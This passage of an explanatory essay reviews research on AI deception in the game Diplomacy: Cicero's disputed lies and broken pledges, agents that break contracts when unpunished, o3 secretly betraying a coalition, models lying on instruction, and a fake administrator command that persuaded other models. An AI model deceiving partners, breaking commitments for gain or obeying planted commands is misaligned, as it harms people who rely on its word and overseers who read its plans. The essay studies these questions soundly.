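Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played five or more. The podcast summary wrongly ranks it second among about 80 players. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

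At Stanford, Brown described this as strong human performance and said he wouldn't call it superhuman. The short turns probably helped. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less noticeable, and they expect formats with longer negotiation to be harder. It is also unclear from the score how much of the success came from good moves and how much from good conversation. Researchers later investigated this using more than 27,000 messages from 24 further games, as described in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

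The opponents did not know they were playing a program. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the team revealed Cicero only after the experiment. In earlier games without conversation, several players had said they tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Brown had feared that people would spot Cicero within a few games and spend the rest testing it. Nobody did, although one player voiced a suspicion in a post-game chat. On No Priors, Brown suggested that when a message seems odd, people assume the other player is distracted or drunk long before they suspect a machine.

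### Two reasons for honesty

Brown has given both a strategic and a technical reason for making Cicero honest. The strategic reason is that a player who lies will find it much harder to work with the victim later, so the gain on the board has to outweigh the damage to the relationship. He told the Stanford class that the best players "rarely lie, but they do lie sometimes", and he made much the same argument to Fridman.

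Trust is worth more the longer players will deal with each other. In Cicero's league, players could not see one another's usernames during a game, and each game ended after eight game years, with two rounds of negotiation per year. A liar therefore risked up to fifteen more rounds of hostility but had little reputation to lose in the next game. Brown's argument should be stronger among people who meet repeatedly under their own names.

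The technical reason, which he gave in the same lecture, is that Cicero could not work out how much a lie would hurt it later. Its value network ignored conversation, so two identical boards had the same value even if Cicero had deceived its ally on one and been truthful on the other. If the team had let Cicero choose its messages by value alone, it could have counted what a lie gained that turn but not the trust it lost for later turns. The team therefore always conditioned its messages on its true intentions. Brown said that a value network could take conversation into account, but that this would need far more data and make everything much more expensive.

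If the strategic reason is right, a program that understood trust would usually choose to be honest, but would lie when the gain was large enough. Cicero never made that choice because its designers imposed honesty as a rule, so its success does not show that a program free to lie would learn not to. Solving the technical problem would remove the technical reason for the rule.

On No Priors, Brown described an exchange in which a player told Cicero that Cicero's units near the border were making them nervous. Cicero replied that it understood, that it was going the other way, and that the player had its word. This was true, and Brown found the message "honestly kind of scary" because it seemed so human. A program planning to attack could have sent the same reassurance, and one with a better model of trust could have calculated whether the lie was worth it.

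## Whether Cicero was honest, and whether honesty pays

The researchers who built Cicero described it in their paper as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them, Mike Lewis, said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They had a good argument, since Cicero based its messages on its current plan and no part of the program searched for useful falsehoods. On this account, Cicero broke promises only because its plan had changed after it made them.

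Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined records of Cicero's games and concluded that it had become "an expert liar". They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth. They leave open whether a program believes or wants anything, and ask only whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. This definition covers much more than lying, which requires a speaker who believes the statement is false. So the two sides can agree about what happened in a game and still disagree about what to call it.

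### What Cicero did in its games

The best example in *AI Deception* comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero reported to Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because the agreement with Germany came first.

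For a human player, that would probably settle the matter. But Cicero recalculated its plan before every message, so the plan could change from attack to defence and back within minutes. Its imperfect filter against contradictory messages also had little to check, because a pledge to help if somebody else invades is not a move. Choosing between these explanations would require the plan behind each message as well as the transcript. Either way, the pledge misled England, and an ally that drops its plans every few minutes without warning is not much safer than one that lies.

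In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterward suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. Cicero broke these promises, but the exchanges don't show that it planned to when it made them.

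Cicero told its plainest falsehood after its servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero because the player would trust it as a fellow human. But Cicero's planning dealt with moves in the game, so the language model was more likely imitating what people write after an absence. Brown described a similar failure to Latent Space in 2025. Players sometimes mentioned something Cicero had said earlier, and Cicero denied it, even accusing them of lying when they pointed out that the message was still in the chat. He blamed the weak language models of the time.

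| What Cicero did | Was it a lie? |
|---|---|
| Pledged to defend England after agreeing to attack | Possibly; it depends on the plan behind the pledge |
| Broke agreements with England and Russia | Not on this evidence |
| Claimed to be on the phone with a girlfriend | It would be from a person; nothing suggests that Cicero represented it as false |
| Denied its own earlier messages | More likely an error |
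| Made small talk while planning an attack | No, it withheld a plan |

The behaviour in the last row is the hardest to judge because the designers intended it. Value-based filtering discarded messages that would have prompted the victim to defend. This fits Park and colleagues' definition better than most of their own examples do, since it happened in game after game and worked by keeping the victim unaware. One could reply that silence only leaves a false belief in place, and that Diplomacy players expect rivals to keep secrets. That defence is fair within the game, but it would be weak for an assistant whose user relies on it for warnings.

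The researchers chose to hide that Cicero was a program. Diplomacy players expect to mislead one another about their moves, but not about whether they are human.

### Promises compared with moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues told players in advance that they would face a program. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats, and gave players ten minutes to negotiate each turn. By the end of a game, the humans could usually tell which opponents were Cicero.

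Cicero still won 20 of the games. But it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good, and the outnumbered humans could hardly gang up on it. The results for each country are better evidence of its strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for humans. As Italy, they were almost level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

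Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's success depended on conversation by having seven copies of it play one another in 180 games, with four silent and three able to send messages. In a third of the games, the three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the recipients saw random messages from old human games. Messages about game actions helped most, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

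So talking helped Cicero very little when it played with copies of itself. But copies have the least need to talk, because each can predict the others well from the board, and the team didn't repeat the test with humans. The team did measure persuasion in the human games. Players entered their intended orders before negotiating, which let the team see when a suggestion changed those orders. Cicero's attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other humans' attempts.

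Conversation does seem to matter when people play each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in webDiplomacy messages, from discussing moves to apologising, in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24, and players who are doing well may have more to talk about. Still, Cicero probably won without much of the advantage that a persuasive human gets from talking.

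To compare honesty, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a parser to translate messages into the moves the senders promised. They counted a promise as broken if the sender's final orders did not include the move.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
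| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

By this count, humans broke promises about twice as often as Cicero. But the detector was crude. About half of the cases it flagged were false alarms, it missed 29% of the real ones, and it couldn't recognise the betrayal of a general alliance. The comparison holds only if the detector made similar mistakes on human and machine messages. The count also doesn't identify lies. The team had logged Cicero's plans, but used them to measure persuasion instead of checking each promise against the plan behind it. That check would do much to settle the dispute with Park and colleagues.

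Human players labelled their own lies, a method the team took from a 2020 study of Diplomacy conversations by Peskov and colleagues. The players admitted to 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages humans sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still large relative gap.

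Their explanation is that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, this supports Brown's strategic argument, because people lied less to opponents who could retaliate. Players may also just have felt less guilty about lying to a program.

Despite Cicero's restraint, players took 14.4% of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They caught only five of the 45 lies that humans told each other. If players can't recognise a lie when they read it, the penalty for lying has to come later, when the orders reveal it.

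### Whether agents that break agreements win

On the day the Fridman episode came out, Google's DeepMind published an experiment on that kind of penalty. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) describes Diplomacy programs that could agree on formal contracts for the next turn. A contract either committed two players to peace or fixed their exact moves. Programs that negotiated and kept their contracts won up to two and a half times as often as programs that couldn't communicate.

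The researchers then added programs that signed contracts and broke them whenever they expected to gain. Those that planned on the assumption that their partners would keep their word won two to three times as often as the honest programs when breaches went unpunished.

They tried two remedies. Some programs refused to deal again with anyone who had broken a contract. Others went further and punished the offender for the rest of the game, by choosing the move with the highest value of

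own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning.

Suppose one move gives the punisher a 20% chance and the offender 15%, and another gives them 17% and 8%. The scores are 5 and 9, so the punisher picks the second move, which lowers its own chances by three percentage points and the offender's by seven. When most of the players punished this way, programs that broke contracts freely won less often than those that kept them.

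The last program in the study learned to cheat only when the gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. In the peace version, that was around turn 82 in games that averaged 101 turns. It kept 99.8% of its contracts. It won 53% of the games in which it broke one, compared with the 14% that would be an equal share among seven players, but it was already strong when it cheated, which explains much of the difference. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers.

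This fits closely with Brown's remark that the best players rarely lie but sometimes do. It also shows how much his argument depends on the other players. These programs detected every breach because the contracts were formal, and they punished breaches because their designers had made them do so. Punishing reduces a program's own chances of winning, so a program designed only to win has a reason to stop, and if enough programs stop, cheating becomes advantageous again. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that keeping cooperation going may take repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system, neither of which Cicero's anonymous league had.

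### Language models at the table

Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that he would love to see the leading language models play Diplomacy against each other, though he understood that they weren't very good at it yet. That June, the publisher Every launched a version with 18 models, seven to a game. Each model could send up to five messages before a turn. According to the headline of Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the most successful models learned to lie and betray.

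Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* describes how OpenAI's o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. o3 then turned and won at the last moment. Anthropic's Claude models kept trying to cooperate even when deception would have helped them survive. These anecdotes don't give a rate of lying for any model.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, did count promises. They had each of four models play France in eight games, without any special training for Diplomacy. One instance of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another judged whether its next orders kept them. The share broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on the kind of promise:

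| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models strategically keep the promises that require the least sacrifice, but mistakes in writing orders could explain much of this pattern. Staying neutral mostly means doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires a correctly written order. In their tests, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, and untrained models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. The judges counted any failure to act as a broken promise, and repeated runs of the judge gave the same verdict on 84% of a sample of 50 messages. The figures are a reason not to rely on these models as allies, but they don't show that the models lied.

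Broken promises did not clearly help or hurt either. In a separate benchmark of 20 games per model, Kimi K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may play and make promises quite differently.

### Whether a readable plan makes an agent safer

Brown recalled in the Latent Space interview that many AI safety researchers had welcomed Cicero. Its messages followed from concrete moves that a person could read, which made it easier to control than a language model with no such constraint. Some of the researchers told him this was potentially a very good way to make AI systems safe.

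A plan that developers can read and set gives them real control over the agent, including the ability to make it deceive. A developer could have made Cicero lie just by giving its language model a false plan to write from.

Duffy and colleagues tested how language models performed under instructions of this kind. They set up a game in which every other power was Turkey's enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. The models playing Turkey did as they were told, even when the method was lying. Lies worked 11% of the time, better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator command telling the recipient to obey worked 31% of the time. The targets were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

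Cicero's reward estimates can also protect the player receiving a proposal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses them to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. This depends on a program being able to calculate who gains from a proposal, which is much harder in ordinary conversation than in the game.

Newer agents usually plan in ordinary text, but the plan is useful for oversight only if they follow it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested this with three frontier models in six simple games. In one, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model broke its announcement, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. This was true in more than 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception.

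That is encouraging for anyone who can read the private plan, though the experiment made a match more likely by asking for the intended action and the public message separately, and by showing the model its own plan again before it made the announcement. An agent that isn't asked to write down its intentions might reveal less. *When Agents Lie* also reports that honesty varied enormously with the setting. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.
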